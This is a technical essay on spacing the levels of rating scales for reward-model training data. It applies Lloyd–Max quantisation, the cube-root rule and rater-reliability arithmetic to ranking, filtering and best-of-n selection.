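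| | Boundaries | Coded values | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ±0.500, ±1.500 | 0, ±0.921, ±1.939 | 0.0880 |
| After one round | ±0.460, ±1.430 | 0, ±0.874, ±1.879 | 0.0841 |
| After two rounds | ±0.437, ±1.377 | 0, ±0.843, ±1.834 | 0.0821 |
| Final design | ±0.382, ±1.244 | 0, ±0.765, ±1.724 | 0.0799 |

Each round moves the outer boundary a little over a quarter of the remaining distance to its final position, so it takes about ten rounds to get within 0.01. Max instead solved the same equations by guessing the first coded value, working outwards using the two conditions in turn, and checking whether the last coded value was the mean of its interval. If it wasn't, he changed the guess.

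### When the algorithm stops too early

A design can meet both conditions without being the best one. Lloyd shows this with a distribution that has two separate groups. Suppose 90% of responses work and 10% fail, quality is spread evenly within each group, and the groups are equally wide, with a wider gap between them. Five levels can be split between the groups in four ways, and all four meet both conditions. The best split gives three levels to the working responses and two to the failures. If the algorithm starts with four and one, it stays there, although the error is 25% higher. Slightly shifting the boundary between the groups doesn't help, because it lies in the gap, where there are no responses to reassign.

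Lloyd credits J. L. Kelly, another researcher at Bell, with an example that doesn't need a gap. Quality runs from −1 to 1, with 10% of responses spread evenly below 0 and 90% spread evenly above it, and the scale has only two levels. If the boundary starts at 0, the interval means are −0.5 and 0.5. Their midpoint is 0, so the algorithm stops at once with a mean squared error of 0.083. A boundary at one third, with coded values of 0 and two thirds, would reduce the error to 0.067. The algorithm reaches that boundary from any starting point slightly above 0.

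The usual remedy is to start from several sets of boundaries and keep the best result. Some distributions need only one start. In 1964 Fleischer published a condition that guarantees a single solution, and it covers any density whose logarithm is concave, such as the normal and the exponential. The guarantee may not hold for a batch that mixes responses from a strong and a weak language model, because the batch's distribution can have two peaks.

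### Five levels for a normal distribution

Max's tables put the boundaries of the five-level design at ±0.3823 and ±1.244. The coded values follow from the midpoint condition.

| Level | Range of perceived quality | Coded value | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1.244 | −1.724 | 11% |
| 2 | −1.244 to −0.382 | −0.765 | 24% |
| 3 | −0.382 to 0.382 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.382 to 1.244 | 0.765 | 24% |
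| 5 | above 1.244 | 1.724 | 11% |

The distortion is 0.080, so these five levels preserve 92% of the variance in perceived quality.

The middle level gets almost three times as many responses as either end. Training raters to even out this imbalance would make the data worse in this case. To give each level 20% of the responses, raters would have to put their boundaries at ±0.253 and ±0.842, which would raise the distortion to 0.103. The top level would then combine responses that are somewhat better than average with outstanding ones.

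The rater of the wine response had boundaries at −1.5, −1.0, 0 and 1.2, measured in standard deviations of true quality. In those units, perceived quality had a standard deviation of 1.25, so the Lloyd–Max boundaries would be about ±0.48 and ±1.55. The rater's own boundaries give a distortion of 0.095 if each level is coded with its interval mean.

For this rater, the distortion is higher with the printed digits from 0 to 4, at 0.110. About half of the excess over 0.080 comes from the boundaries and half from the evenly spaced digits. Because the digits are in arbitrary units, we calculate the distortion after the best possible shift and stretch, which makes it one minus the squared correlation between digits and perceived quality. *Grouping Continuous Data in Discrete Intervals* (Shaw, Huffman and Haviland, 1987) also used squared correlations to study how much information grouping loses.

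### Does unequal spacing help?

Commercial converters in 1960 could only divide a signal into equal steps, so Max also calculated the best equally spaced design for a normal distribution. Both sets of figures are below. Lloyd's separate calculations for two, four and eight levels agree with Max's optimal designs to within 0.0001.

| Levels | Distortion, Lloyd–Max | Distortion, best equal spacing | Extra error from equal spacing |
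|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3634 | 0.3634 | none |
| 3 | 0.1902 | 0.1902 | none |
| 4 | 0.1175 | 0.1188 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.0799 | 0.0822 | 3% |
| 6 | 0.0580 | 0.0607 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.0440 | 0.0469 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.0345 | 0.0374 | 8% |

With two or three levels, the best design for a normal distribution is equally spaced. The extra distortion from equal spacing grows with the number of levels and reaches 43% at 36 levels, but rating scales are rarely that long. On a five-level scale, optimal spacing reduces the distortion from 0.082 to 0.080, while adding a sixth equally spaced level would reduce it to 0.061. If perceived quality is roughly normal, there is little reason to bother with uneven spacing.

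Most of the small gain at five levels doesn't require raters to change anything. The best equally spaced design has boundaries at about ±0.42 and ±1.26. Keeping those boundaries and replacing the evenly spaced coded values with interval means lowers the distortion to 0.0805, about three quarters of the possible improvement. Whoever writes the training code can do this after the ratings are collected.

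Calculating the boundaries and interval means requires only the share of responses at each level and an assumption about the distribution of perceived quality. Suppose raters gave the five levels, from worst to best, to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of responses. If perceived quality is normally distributed, the boundaries lie at −1.64, −1.04, −0.39 and 0.67 standard deviations from the mean, and the interval means are −2.06, −1.30, −0.69, 0.13 and 1.27. The means of the fourth and fifth levels are nearly twice as far apart as those of the second and third. These distances depend heavily on the assumption that quality is normally distributed.

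Coded values can also add more distortion than Max's table suggests, because the equal steps in the table are well chosen. HelpSteer2-Preference, for example, skips 0 when numbering its six graded answers, which makes the middle step twice as large as the others. If the perceived differences between responses were normally distributed and raters used the Lloyd–Max boundaries, the best coded values would be ±0.32, ±1.00 and ±1.89. The middle step would then be 0.64, slightly smaller than the next step of 0.68. Even with the best possible rescaling, the dataset's numbering gives a distortion of 0.095, which is worse than that of a well-designed scale with only five levels. Numbering the answers −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 would reduce this to 0.062. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows where the raters' actual boundaries were, but skipping 0 does add distortion if the numbers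 are used as quantities in training.

### Mostly good responses, with a few bad ones

The case for equal spacing is much weaker when the distribution is skewed. Suppose most responses are close to perfect and a few are very bad. A response's *shortfall* is its distance below a perfect response, and we assume shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. About 63% of responses then have a shortfall below the average, and 5% have a shortfall more than three times the average. The standard deviation is 1, so distortions can be compared directly with those for the normal distribution.

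For each number of levels, the exponential distribution has exactly one optimal quantiser, for which *Asymptotics of the maximal radius of an $L^r$-optimal sequence of quantizers* (2008) gives a formula. It is also possible to construct the design from the bad end. In this distribution, the responses beyond any boundary exceed it by 1 on average. The coded value of the worst level must therefore be 1 above the last boundary, and by the midpoint condition the coded value of the next level must be 1 below it. The interval-mean condition then determines how wide that next level is, and the process continues towards zero. For five levels the result is:

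| Level | Shortfall | Width | Coded value | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (best) | 0 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 45.1% |
| 4 | 0.60 to 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.35 to 2.37 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 2.37 to 3.97 | 1.59 | 2.97 | 7.4% |
| 1 (worst) | above 3.97 | no limit | 4.97 | 1.9% |

The distortion is 0.073. The best equally spaced design has boundaries at about 0.80, 1.78, 2.76 and 3.74. Its distortion is 0.094, which is 29% higher. For the normal distribution, the difference was 3%.

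An optimal design with only four levels has a distortion of 0.109 on this material, so equal spacing wastes about 60% of the benefit of adding a fifth level, compared with 6% for the normal distribution. Recoding each level afterwards as the mean of its interval lowers the distortion of the equally spaced design to 0.085, which leaves a little more than half of the loss from equal spacing. Reducing it further would require raters to use different boundaries.

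If most of the responses are good, the scale should have more levels for good responses than for bad ones. The labels "flawless", "one small slip", "several slips", "seriously flawed" and "useless" would probably suit such responses better than five labels with "average" in the middle.

### The cube-root rule

There is also a shortcut that avoids the algorithm, at least when the number of levels is large. Each level is then so narrow that the density hardly changes within it. The mean squared error inside an interval of width *w* is *w*²/12, as for any evenly spread quantity. If *g(x)* is the density of levels, meaning the fraction of all levels per unit of quality, the width near *x* is 1/(*L g(x)*). The total error is approximately

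$$D \approx \frac{1}{12L^2}\int \frac{f(x)}{g(x)^2}\,dx$$

Since *g* has to integrate to 1, putting more levels in one place means having fewer elsewhere. The error is smallest when

$$g(x) = \frac{f(x)^{1/3}}{\int f(t)^{1/3}\,dt}$$

Levels should thus be closer together where responses are more common, but not in proportion. Where responses are eight times as dense, levels should be only twice as dense. Lloyd credits this rule to Panter and Dite (1951) and shows that it follows from his own conditions as the number of levels grows.

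Rating scales have few levels, so we should check the rule at *L* = 5. The cube root of a standard normal density has the shape of a normal density with a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73. Dividing this distribution into five equally probable parts gives boundaries at ±0.439 and ±1.458. The optimal boundaries are ±0.382 and ±1.244, so the rule puts them about 15% and 17% too far out. Lloyd made a similar check for the outermost boundary and called the approximation "surprisingly good", though with eight levels it gave 1.99 instead of 1.75.

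The corresponding formula for the error is less accurate. For a normal distribution it gives *D* ≈ 2.72/*L*², or 0.109 at five levels, 36% above the true value of 0.080. At 36 levels it is still about 6% too high. The derivation leaves out the two end levels, which is reasonable with 100 levels but not with five, where the ends hold 21% of the responses.

Even so, slightly misplaced boundaries may do little harm. The table below compares four ways to place the boundaries of a five-level scale, all using interval means as coded values.

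| Placement | Distortion, normal | Distortion, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd–Max | 0.0799 | 0.0731 |
| Boundaries of the best equally spaced design | 0.0805 | 0.0846 |
| Cube-root rule | 0.0847 | 0.0774 |
| Equal share of responses at each level | 0.1030 | 0.2127 |

For normally distributed quality, equal spacing is better than the cube-root rule, even though the rule is meant to improve on it. For the skewed batch, the rule gets within 6% of the optimum and clearly beats equal spacing. Giving each level an equal share of responses is the worst choice in both cases. In the skewed batch, that puts everything with a shortfall above 1.61 on one level, so a mediocre response gets the same rating as a terrible one.

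### What the design assumes

All these designs require knowing the underlying distribution, but developers see only the labels. On a five-level scale, any set of response shares could come from a normal distribution with one set of boundaries or an exponential distribution with another. A developer could estimate the distribution by asking a few raters to judge a sample on a much finer scale, but the raters' habits in using that scale would affect the shape of the estimate.

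Lloyd also assumed that the distribution doesn't change over time, but the responses raters see change whenever developers update the language model that writes them.

Minimizing squared error may also be the wrong goal. It treats an error of a given size as equally bad at every level of quality, which doesn't suit a project meant mainly to identify the best response or catch the dangerous ones. Nordio, Tarable and colleagues (2015), in *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring*, point out that scores with only three or five levels make items of similar quality indistinguishable, which is a serious problem when the task is to find the best one.

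Finally, a transmitter applies its boundaries exactly, and Lloyd assumed that every label reached the receiver without error. A rater may draw the line between "mostly helpful" and "extremely helpful" in different places at different times. Even with steady boundaries, error would account for 36% of the variance in the impressions of the person who rated the wine response, while rounding those impressions to a five-level Lloyd–Max scale would lose 8%.

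## How does the best spacing change with what the ratings are for?

Lloyd–Max design suits a developer who wants to know how good each response is. A developer who only wants to rank responses, or to find the best one, should put the boundaries elsewhere, because what matters then is that the ratings can't show which of two responses at the same level is better. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations in this section assume that raters make no errors, because errors would make it harder to see how the purpose of the ratings changes the best spacing.

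### Ranking

If raters make no errors, two responses on different levels are always in the right order, and two on the same level are tied. Let *p*ₖ be the share of responses at level *k*. The chance that two randomly chosen responses both land there is *p*ₖ², so the scale separates this share of all pairs:

$$1-\sum_{k=1}^{L}p_k^2$$

The best scale for ranking therefore has the smallest possible sum of squared shares. A little algebra shows when that happens:

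$$\sum_{k=1}^{L}p_k^2=\frac{1}{L}+\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(p_k-\frac{1}{L}\right)^2$$

The last term is zero only when every level holds the same share. Shan, Sun and Wang (2026) prove this equal-shares rule in *Two is better than one*, which studies platforms that ask different users different yes-or-no questions.

With five levels, equal shares have squares that sum to 5 × 0.2², or 0.20, so the scale separates 80% of pairs. The Lloyd–Max design for a normal distribution has shares of 10.7%, 24.4%, 29.8%, 24.4% and 10.7%. Their squares sum to 2 × 0.0114 + 2 × 0.0597 + 0.0887, or 0.231, so it separates 77%. The loss is larger for the skewed batch of mostly good responses, where the Lloyd–Max design puts 45% of responses on the top level and separates only 68% of pairs.

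The label counts are enough to calculate the share of response pairs in which the two responses got different levels, with no assumption about the distribution of quality. If raters gave the five levels to 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25% of responses, that share is 72.5%.

Psychometricians have used the same count for decades in Ferguson's δ, which is the share of pairs of people to whom a questionnaire gives different scores, divided by the largest share possible with that number of levels. *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (Hankins, 2008) tried to revive the measure, which it traced to Thurlow and Ferguson. In *Understanding Ferguson's δ*, Terluin, Knol and colleagues (2009) replied that researchers should drop it. They took 30 imaginary people spread evenly over ten levels and added enough random error to their scores to lower reliability to 0.86. By their formula, δ fell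 only from 1 to 0.98, although the error had separated some people with identical true scores and reversed the order of others. For one depression questionnaire, they calculated a δ of 0.295 among employees, 85% of whom scored zero, and 0.977 among patients with depressive symptoms.

The difference between the two groups is a good reason not to use δ to compare questionnaires. It matters less when placing boundaries for a known batch of responses, because the boundaries should fit that batch's distribution. The objection about error is harder to answer, because putting an equal share of responses in each level maximizes the number of separated pairs whether or not the differences between them are real.

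### When large gaps matter more

The equal-shares rule counts a tie between two nearly identical responses as just as bad as a tie between a decent response and a superb one. A developer might prefer to weight each pair by the gap between the two responses. Shan and colleagues show that if the gap is a difference in percentile rank, the loss within a level grows with the cube of its share, so equal shares are still best.

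Gaps in quality itself lead to a different rule. Suppose we move boundary *b*ₖ up slightly. The responses right at the boundary drop to level *k*, where they tie with everything on that level, and they no longer tie with the responses on level *k* + 1. If *c*ₖ is the mean quality at level *k*, the weighted loss and gain balance when

$$p_k\,(b_k-c_k)=p_{k+1}\,(c_{k+1}-b_k)$$

This puts the boundary at the mean of all the responses on the two neighbouring levels taken together. Under equal shares, it lies at their median. Lloyd–Max design puts it midway between the two levels' separate means, however many responses each level holds. Here are the results for five levels, with the normal distribution and the skewed batch from the previous section:

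| Position of each boundary | Pairs separated, normal | Pairs separated, skewed | Distortion, normal | Distortion, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two levels' means (Lloyd–Max) | 77% | 68% | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| Mean of both levels together (ranking weighted by quality gap) | 79% | 78% | 0.088 | 0.121 |
| Median of both levels together (ranking, equal shares) | 80% | 80% | 0.103 | 0.213 |

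For normally distributed quality, the gap-weighted boundaries are about ±0.30 and ±1.00, between those for equal shares and those of the Lloyd–Max design. The choice among the three designs hardly matters here if large gaps count for more, because each preserves between 94% and 95% of the total gap between pairs. In the skewed batch, equal shares give a better ranking but nearly three times the distortion.

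A developer might also care only about pairs in which the better response is in the top half. Shan and colleagues find that the best scale for this case puts the whole bottom half on one level and divides the top half evenly among the others. With five levels, the lowest holds 50% of responses and each of the others holds 12.5%. This scale separates 92% of the relevant pairs, compared with 85% for five levels with equal shares.

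### Finding the best item

Finer levels at the top of the scale are even more valuable when the only aim is to find the best response. Suppose a developer collects 16 responses to a question, has someone rate them on a five-level scale, and picks at random from those with the highest rating. Quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The last design in the table has boundaries at the 75th, 87th, 94th and 98th percentiles, chosen by trial and error.

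| Five-level design | Chance of picking the best of 16 | Average quality of the pick | Share of all pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40% | 1.38 | 80% |
| Lloyd–Max for the normal distribution | 57% | 1.57 | 77% |
| Boundaries crowded at the top | 80% | 1.72 | 42% |

The best of 16 responses has an average quality of 1.77, so the crowded design loses very little. It would work badly for most other purposes, because three quarters of all responses share its bottom level and its distortion is 0.41. The best design for ranking all responses is the worst at finding the top one, because about three of the 16 responses usually share its highest level.

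Nordio and colleagues studied this problem in a simulation of crowd workers. Each simulated worker perceives an item's true quality plus a normally distributed error. An algorithm collects ratings in rounds, and later rounds cover only the items that could still be the best. The goal is to minimize the probability of picking an item that isn't the best, so picking the second-best item counts as much as picking the worst.

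Nordio and colleagues used Lloyd's algorithm to place the boundaries, but first they had to decide which distribution to give it. They considered three:

- the perceived quality of any item in the collection
- the perceived quality of the best item alone
- a mixture of all the items' distributions, with more weight on items that rank higher

The other two are extreme cases of the mixture, one with equal weights and one with all the weight on the best item. In the simulations, each item had half the weight of the one ranked just above it, so the top seven items got 99% of the weight.

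In the main simulation, 256 items were evenly spaced in quality. A scale with 32 equally spaced levels performed much worse than unrounded scores because it put about eight items on each level, so the eight best items shared a level. When Nordio and colleagues ran Lloyd's algorithm on the weighted mixture, 32 and 8 levels both performed nearly as well as unrounded scores. The exact weights made little difference unless they were nearly equal. Eight levels were also enough when quality was normally distributed and the budget averaged only three ratings per item.

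Biased workers, who rate everything too high or too low, made the task harder. The algorithm estimated and corrected for each worker's bias, but it needed 16 levels to keep the loss from rounding small, probably because a severe worker's impressions of the best items fall below the part of the scale where the boundaries are close together. With only four levels, results got worse when each worker rated more items, even though more ratings should have made the bias easier to estimate. Nordio and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the bias correction and the rounding.

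All the workers in this study were simulated, and they were exceptionally reliable. In the main simulation, the standard deviation of their error was half the gap between neighbouring items, which implies a reliability above 0.999. In the runs with bias, reliability was 0.9 before counting the bias, compared with 0.64 for the person who rated the wine response. The simulated workers also applied boundaries that separated the top few items out of 256, and it is hard to imagine wording that would get people to do that.

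There is theoretical support for designing around the best items. *Distributed Functional Scalar Quantization Simplified* (2012) extends the cube-root rule to cases where the ratings feed into a further calculation. If γ(*x*) measures how strongly a small error at quality *x* changes the final result, the density of levels should be

$$g(x)\propto\left(\gamma^2(x)\,f(x)\right)^{1/3}$$

If the final result is the quality of the best of *n* responses, an error in rating a response of quality *x* matters only if that response is the best. This happens with probability *F(x)*ⁿ⁻¹, where *F(x)* is the share of responses below *x*. Setting γ² to this probability makes γ²*f* proportional to the distribution of the best response's quality, the second option that Nordio and colleagues considered. When the result is instead a median, as in an example from *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing*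 (2008), the levels are closest together near the centre. Both rules assume many levels, so they show where to add detail but not where to put four boundaries.

### Why fewer options can appear to win

Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, found many cases in which a finer scale was worse than a coarser one, even with raters who made no mistakes. In their model, items have true scores from 0 to 100, and the scale divides this range into levels of equal width. The levels are coded as evenly spaced values from 0 to 100, so two levels become 0 and 100, and three become 0, 50 and 100. The error is the difference between the average coded value and the average true score.

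For example, half the scores might be close to 30 and half close to 60, for a true average of 45. With two levels, the 30s become 0 and the 60s become 100, so the average is 50, an error of 5. With three levels, the 30s become 0 and the 60s become 50, so the average is 25, an error of 20.

Ganzfried and Yusuf generated 100,000 random distributions of scores to see how common such cases are. Two levels were more accurate than three in 37% of the distributions, though three had the lower average error (0.86 against 1.31). When they compared scales of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 levels, the ten-level scale was the most accurate only 53% of the time.

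The result depends on the assumption that the number of levels alone determines the coded values. Both scales in the example put the 30s and the 60s on separate levels, so if a developer coded each level as the mean of its scores, both scales would have values of 30 and 60 and no error. Coding levels this way reproduces the true average whatever the number of levels, so the measure that Ganzfried and Yusuf used could no longer distinguish between scales.

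Measuring only the average also lets errors cancel. The two-level scale is 30 too low for half the items and 40 too high for the rest, while the three-level scale is too low for both halves, by 30 and 10 respectively. Item by item, the three-level scale is better, with a mean squared error of 500 against 1,250. But cancellation only partly explains the two-level scale's advantage on the average, because in a second version of the model, where the coded values are the midpoints of the levels, the two-level scale also has the lower mean squared error item by item, at 125 against 139.

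The model is still a useful warning about fixed numbers. In one variant, the simulated raters avoided the ends of a ten-level scale numbered 0 to 9, so scores below 3 became 3 and scores above 7 became 7. Two levels then beat ten in 93% of cases. Cutting off more of the bottom than the top raises the average score from about 4.5 to 4.8, which is 3.3 points out of 99. (The paper gives an average error of 0.74 for this case, which seems to have been copied by mistake from the symmetrical case before it.) Raters reluctant to give very low scores would produce the same bias, and a developer could correct much of it by changing the numbers assigned to the levels.

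### Keeping information about something else

Sometimes a rating is used only as evidence of another fact, such as whether a response contains a dangerous instruction. The levels should then preserve information about that fact, even if they describe the rater's impression badly. Engineers measure this information with *mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the target that comes from knowing the level. *Information-Distilling Quantizers* (Bhatt, Nazer and colleagues, 2018) studies how much of it remains when a quantiser has few levels.

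In the standard example, the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the observer sees it with normally distributed noise. Splitting the noisy value into two levels at 0 preserves at least 2/π, or 64%, of its information about the target. The same constant appears when Nordio and colleagues compare exact scores with simple choices. If two items are almost equal in quality, choices require about π/2 times as many workers as scores to identify the better one equally often.

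Two levels don't always do so well. Suppose 2% of responses are dangerous, and raters notice a warning sign in half of these and in 5% of the safe ones. Only 17% of the responses with a warning sign are dangerous. If the levels were "probably safe" and "probably dangerous", a rater who took the words literally would label every response "probably safe", and the labels would carry no information. The levels "no warning sign" and "some warning sign" would be much more useful. Bhatt and colleagues prove that when the evidence is weak, a boundary where the best guess changes can be arbitrarily worse than the best boundary. For some distributions, no pair of levels preserves a fixed fraction of the information, and the number of levels needed to do so grows slowly as the evidence gets weaker.

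### What this means for reward data

Developers use reward models in ways that resemble all of these purposes. In *best-of-n selection*, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. The worked example with 16 responses suggests that these ratings should distinguish good responses from excellent ones, and can treat everything below the top quarter as equal. A scale whose highest level is "no serious problems" would work poorly, because most responses from a capable model would get the top rating.

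Filtering needs detail at the other end of the scale, among the worst responses. If a developer wants to discard the worst 2% of responses and the scale has five equally used levels, the bottom level holds 20% of them, so nine out of ten discarded responses would be acceptable. With the Lloyd–Max design for a normal distribution, about four in five would still be acceptable. If raters made no errors, a single boundary at the second percentile would be enough, and the remaining levels could be used for any other purpose.

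Training on pairs is closer to ranking, because a tie doesn't show the reward model which response is better. The pairs used in training are responses to the same request, which tend to be more alike than two responses from anywhere in the dataset. If raters used all seven levels of a scale equally, 14% of random pairs would tie. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where one small language model wrote all the responses, ratings on a seven-level scale tied 41% of pairs. The difference may be due partly to unequal use of the levels and partly to the similarity of the responses. A developer who wants fewer ties should therefore count them within requests, because labels can be spread evenly over the whole dataset while many of these pairs still tie.

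These recommendations come from arithmetic, not from experiments that trained reward models on differently spaced scales. The closest theoretical work concerns online marketplaces. In *Designing Optimal Binary Rating Systems*, Garg and Johari (2018) calculated how often items of each quality should receive a positive rating so that a platform learns their order as fast as possible. If the platform mainly wants to find its worst sellers, those in the top half should all receive positive ratings at least 80% of the time, which leaves the rates below 80% for distinguishing sellers in the bottom half.

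They also give an example with three items, in which the best gets positive ratings 50% of the time and the worst 10%. If the order of all three matters equally, the middle item should get them about 28% of the time. If it got them 49% of the time, a few ratings would be enough to identify the worst item, but it would take a great many to tell the best from the middle one. The same question can therefore need few ratings for filtering and a great many for best-of-n selection, even if every rater is honest.

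One set of labels often has to serve several purposes, and a five-level scale has only four boundaries to divide among them. Crowding the boundaries at the top also makes the levels there hard for raters to tell apart. In the best-of-16 design, neighbouring boundaries are 0.43 to 0.50 standard deviations of perceived quality apart, while the errors of the person who rated the wine response had a standard deviation of 0.6 in the same units.

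## How does rater noise change the number of levels worth having?

Every rater's impression is partly error, and a finer scale records the error along with the quality. The benefit of adding levels therefore depends on how reliable the rater is. If quality and error are both normally distributed, a short formula gives this benefit for a single rater. Using several raters per response requires a separate analysis, because their errors can recover some of the detail that rounding removes.

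### Estimate first, then round

Let θ be true quality and *x* perceived quality. The best guess at θ from *x*, in terms of squared error, is the average true quality of all responses that give the same impression. Call this estimate *m(x)*. If the scale then replaces the impression with a coded value *c*, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(\theta-c)^2\right]=E\left[(\theta-m(x))^2\right]+E\left[(m(x)-c)^2\right]$$

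The cross term is zero because, among responses with the same *x*, θ − *m(x)* averages zero while *m(x)* − *c* is constant. Rater error causes the first term, which no choice of scale can reduce. The second term is the error from rounding the estimate, so the best scale is the Lloyd–Max design for *m(x)*.

Engineers worked this out for measurements such as speech recorded in a noisy room. *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding* (Kostina and Verdú, 2014) credits Dobrushin and Tsybakov with introducing the problem. Sakrison showed that estimating first and then compressing the estimate is optimal for long sequences under squared error. Wolf and Ziv showed that the same method is optimal even for a single observation, which is the case that matters for a rating. *On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) also credits Wolf and Ziv with this optimal structure.

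With normal distributions, an average quality of 0 and reliability *R*, the estimate is simply *m(x)* = *Rx*. The person who rated the wine response had a reliability of 0.64 and an impression of −0.1, so the best estimate was −0.064. As a share of the variance of true quality, the rater's error leaves 1 − *R*. The estimates themselves have a variance of *R*, and rounding loses a share *D* of that, where *D* is the Lloyd–Max distortion. The total is

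$$\text{total error}=(1-R)+R\,D$$

| Reliability | 2 levels | 3 levels | 5 levels | 7 levels | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

At a reliability of 0.9, going from five levels to seven removes almost a fifth of the error. At 0.5 it removes about 3%, and at 0.15 it makes no visible difference.

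If everything is normally distributed, the estimate of true quality is perceived quality multiplied by a constant, so the Lloyd–Max boundaries for perceived quality are still the best ones and noise only shrinks the coded values. For the wine rater, responses on the top level of a five-level Lloyd–Max scale have an average perceived quality of 2.16 but an average true quality of 1.38.

The boundaries do move for other distributions. Suppose half the responses are correct, with a true quality of 1, and half are wrong, with a true quality of −1. If the rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.75, an impression of 0.3 means a 74% chance that the response is correct, an impression of 1 means 97%, and an impression of 2 means 99.9%. A boundary between 1 and 2 would be nearly useless, even though those impressions feel very different to the rater, so the levels should be close together near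 0, where the rater is unsure.

The split into two parts also depends on squared error. Kostina and Verdú analyse the case where a designer wants to keep the error below a limit with high probability. The noisy problem is then no longer equivalent to rounding a clean estimate, because averaging over the noise removes its variability.

### How reliable are single ratings?

Ratings of street safety can be noisy. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people looked at photographs of streets in Huddersfield, in northern England, imagined standing there, and rated how safe they felt from 1 to 5. They gave 3,669 ratings of 494 images over 70 sessions. Two people who saw the same image differed by 1.17 points on average.

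Parkinson and colleagues measured reliability by repeatedly splitting each image's raters into two random halves and correlating the halves' averages. The mean correlation was 0.356, which implies a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings and about 0.138 for a single rating. The single-rating figure is approximate because the calculation treats every image as having the same number of ratings. Images had a mean of 7.4 ratings but a median of 5, and using 5 would give about 0.18. The figure is also for ratings already rounded to a five-level scale. If that rounding removed 8% of the variance in the raters' impressions, as in a Lloyd–Max design, the impressions had a reliability of about 0.15, the bottom row of the table, and seven levels would hardly have helped.

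Some of this "error" is real disagreement, because a street can feel safe to one person and threatening to another. It counts as error only because the goal is to estimate how people feel on average. The same is true of preferences about a chatbot's tone.

Estimates of rater reliability for text vary widely. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers compared 60 pairs of texts written by language models, and the reliability of one reader's judgement averaged 0.08. Averaging seven readers' judgements raised it to only 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for narrative complexity to 0.62 for empathy. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people rated language models' interpretations of what someone had said, and single ratings had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026),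 nine annotators scored 300 model responses, and the average correlation between two annotators was 0.967.

The same raters can be much more reliable on one task than another. In Li and colleagues' experiment with twelve students, the panel figures on the 0–5 scale imply a single-student reliability of 0.79 for sentence similarity, 0.53 for summaries, 0.43 for open-ended questions and 0.38 for truthfulness.

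The published agreement figures for preference datasets are harder to use. Squared-weighted kappa is usually close to reliability, and Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. But in HelpSteer2, the same team excluded about half of all annotations, partly because of disagreement. The first-round HelpSteer2 kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness is probably a better guide to what an ordinary rater produces. First-round agreement on coherence was only 0.169, perhaps partly because nearly all the responses were coherent and the ratings therefore varied little.

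The table below uses these figures to compare two ways of improving a five-level rating. Reductions in error are given as shares of the variance of true quality. The reductions for a second rater assume that impressions are not rounded.

| Judgement | Reliability of one rating | Error removed by unlimited levels | Error removed by a second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two texts for psychological depth | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
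| Safety of a street | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Answer to an open-ended question | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Helpfulness in HelpSteer2, first round | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Interpretation of what someone said | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Responses scored by nine annotators | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The second rater helps more whenever reliability is below about 0.85, which is the case in every row but the last. However, adding a second rater also doubles the cost.

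### When finer levels make raters noisier

The calculations so far assume that reliability is the same on every scale, which may not be true. A rater who hesitates between a 5 and a 6 may choose almost at random, and wording that marks six boundaries is harder to remember than wording that marks four.

Coded ratings preserve a share *R*(1 − *D*) of the variance of true quality, which is 0.920*R* with five levels and 0.956*R* with seven. Going from five levels to seven therefore helps only if the reliability *R* of the seven-level scale is more than 0.920/0.956, or about 96%, of that of the five-level scale.

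| Change in the number of levels | Largest fall in reliability that still pays |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 21% |
| 3 to 5 | 12% |
| 5 to 7 | 4% |
| 7 to 9 | 2% |

These are relative falls, so a reliability of 0.64 can drop to 0.62 before seven levels become worse than five. More reliable raters can tolerate a larger increase in error. At a reliability of 0.9, the standard deviation of their error can grow by 18% before seven levels become worse, compared with 5% at 0.64 and only 2% at 0.14. Noisy raters gain least from a finer scale, and if the extra levels confuse them, a smaller increase in error is enough to cancel that gain.

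A fall of 4% would be hard to detect. At a reliability of 0.64, comparing two separate batches would require roughly 4,800 responses in each, with two raters per response, for the difference to reach two standard errors. Having the same raters judge the same responses on both scales would reduce that number, but the raters might remember their earlier answers.

Developers can measure the combined effect of rounding and any extra confusion by correlating two raters' labels. When raters are noisy, this correlation is close to *R*(1 − *D*). If it is higher with seven levels than with five, the seven-level labels are probably better. Preston and Colman's retest correlations, 0.91 for five levels and 0.93 for seven, also combine both effects, but they don't show whether different raters would agree more.

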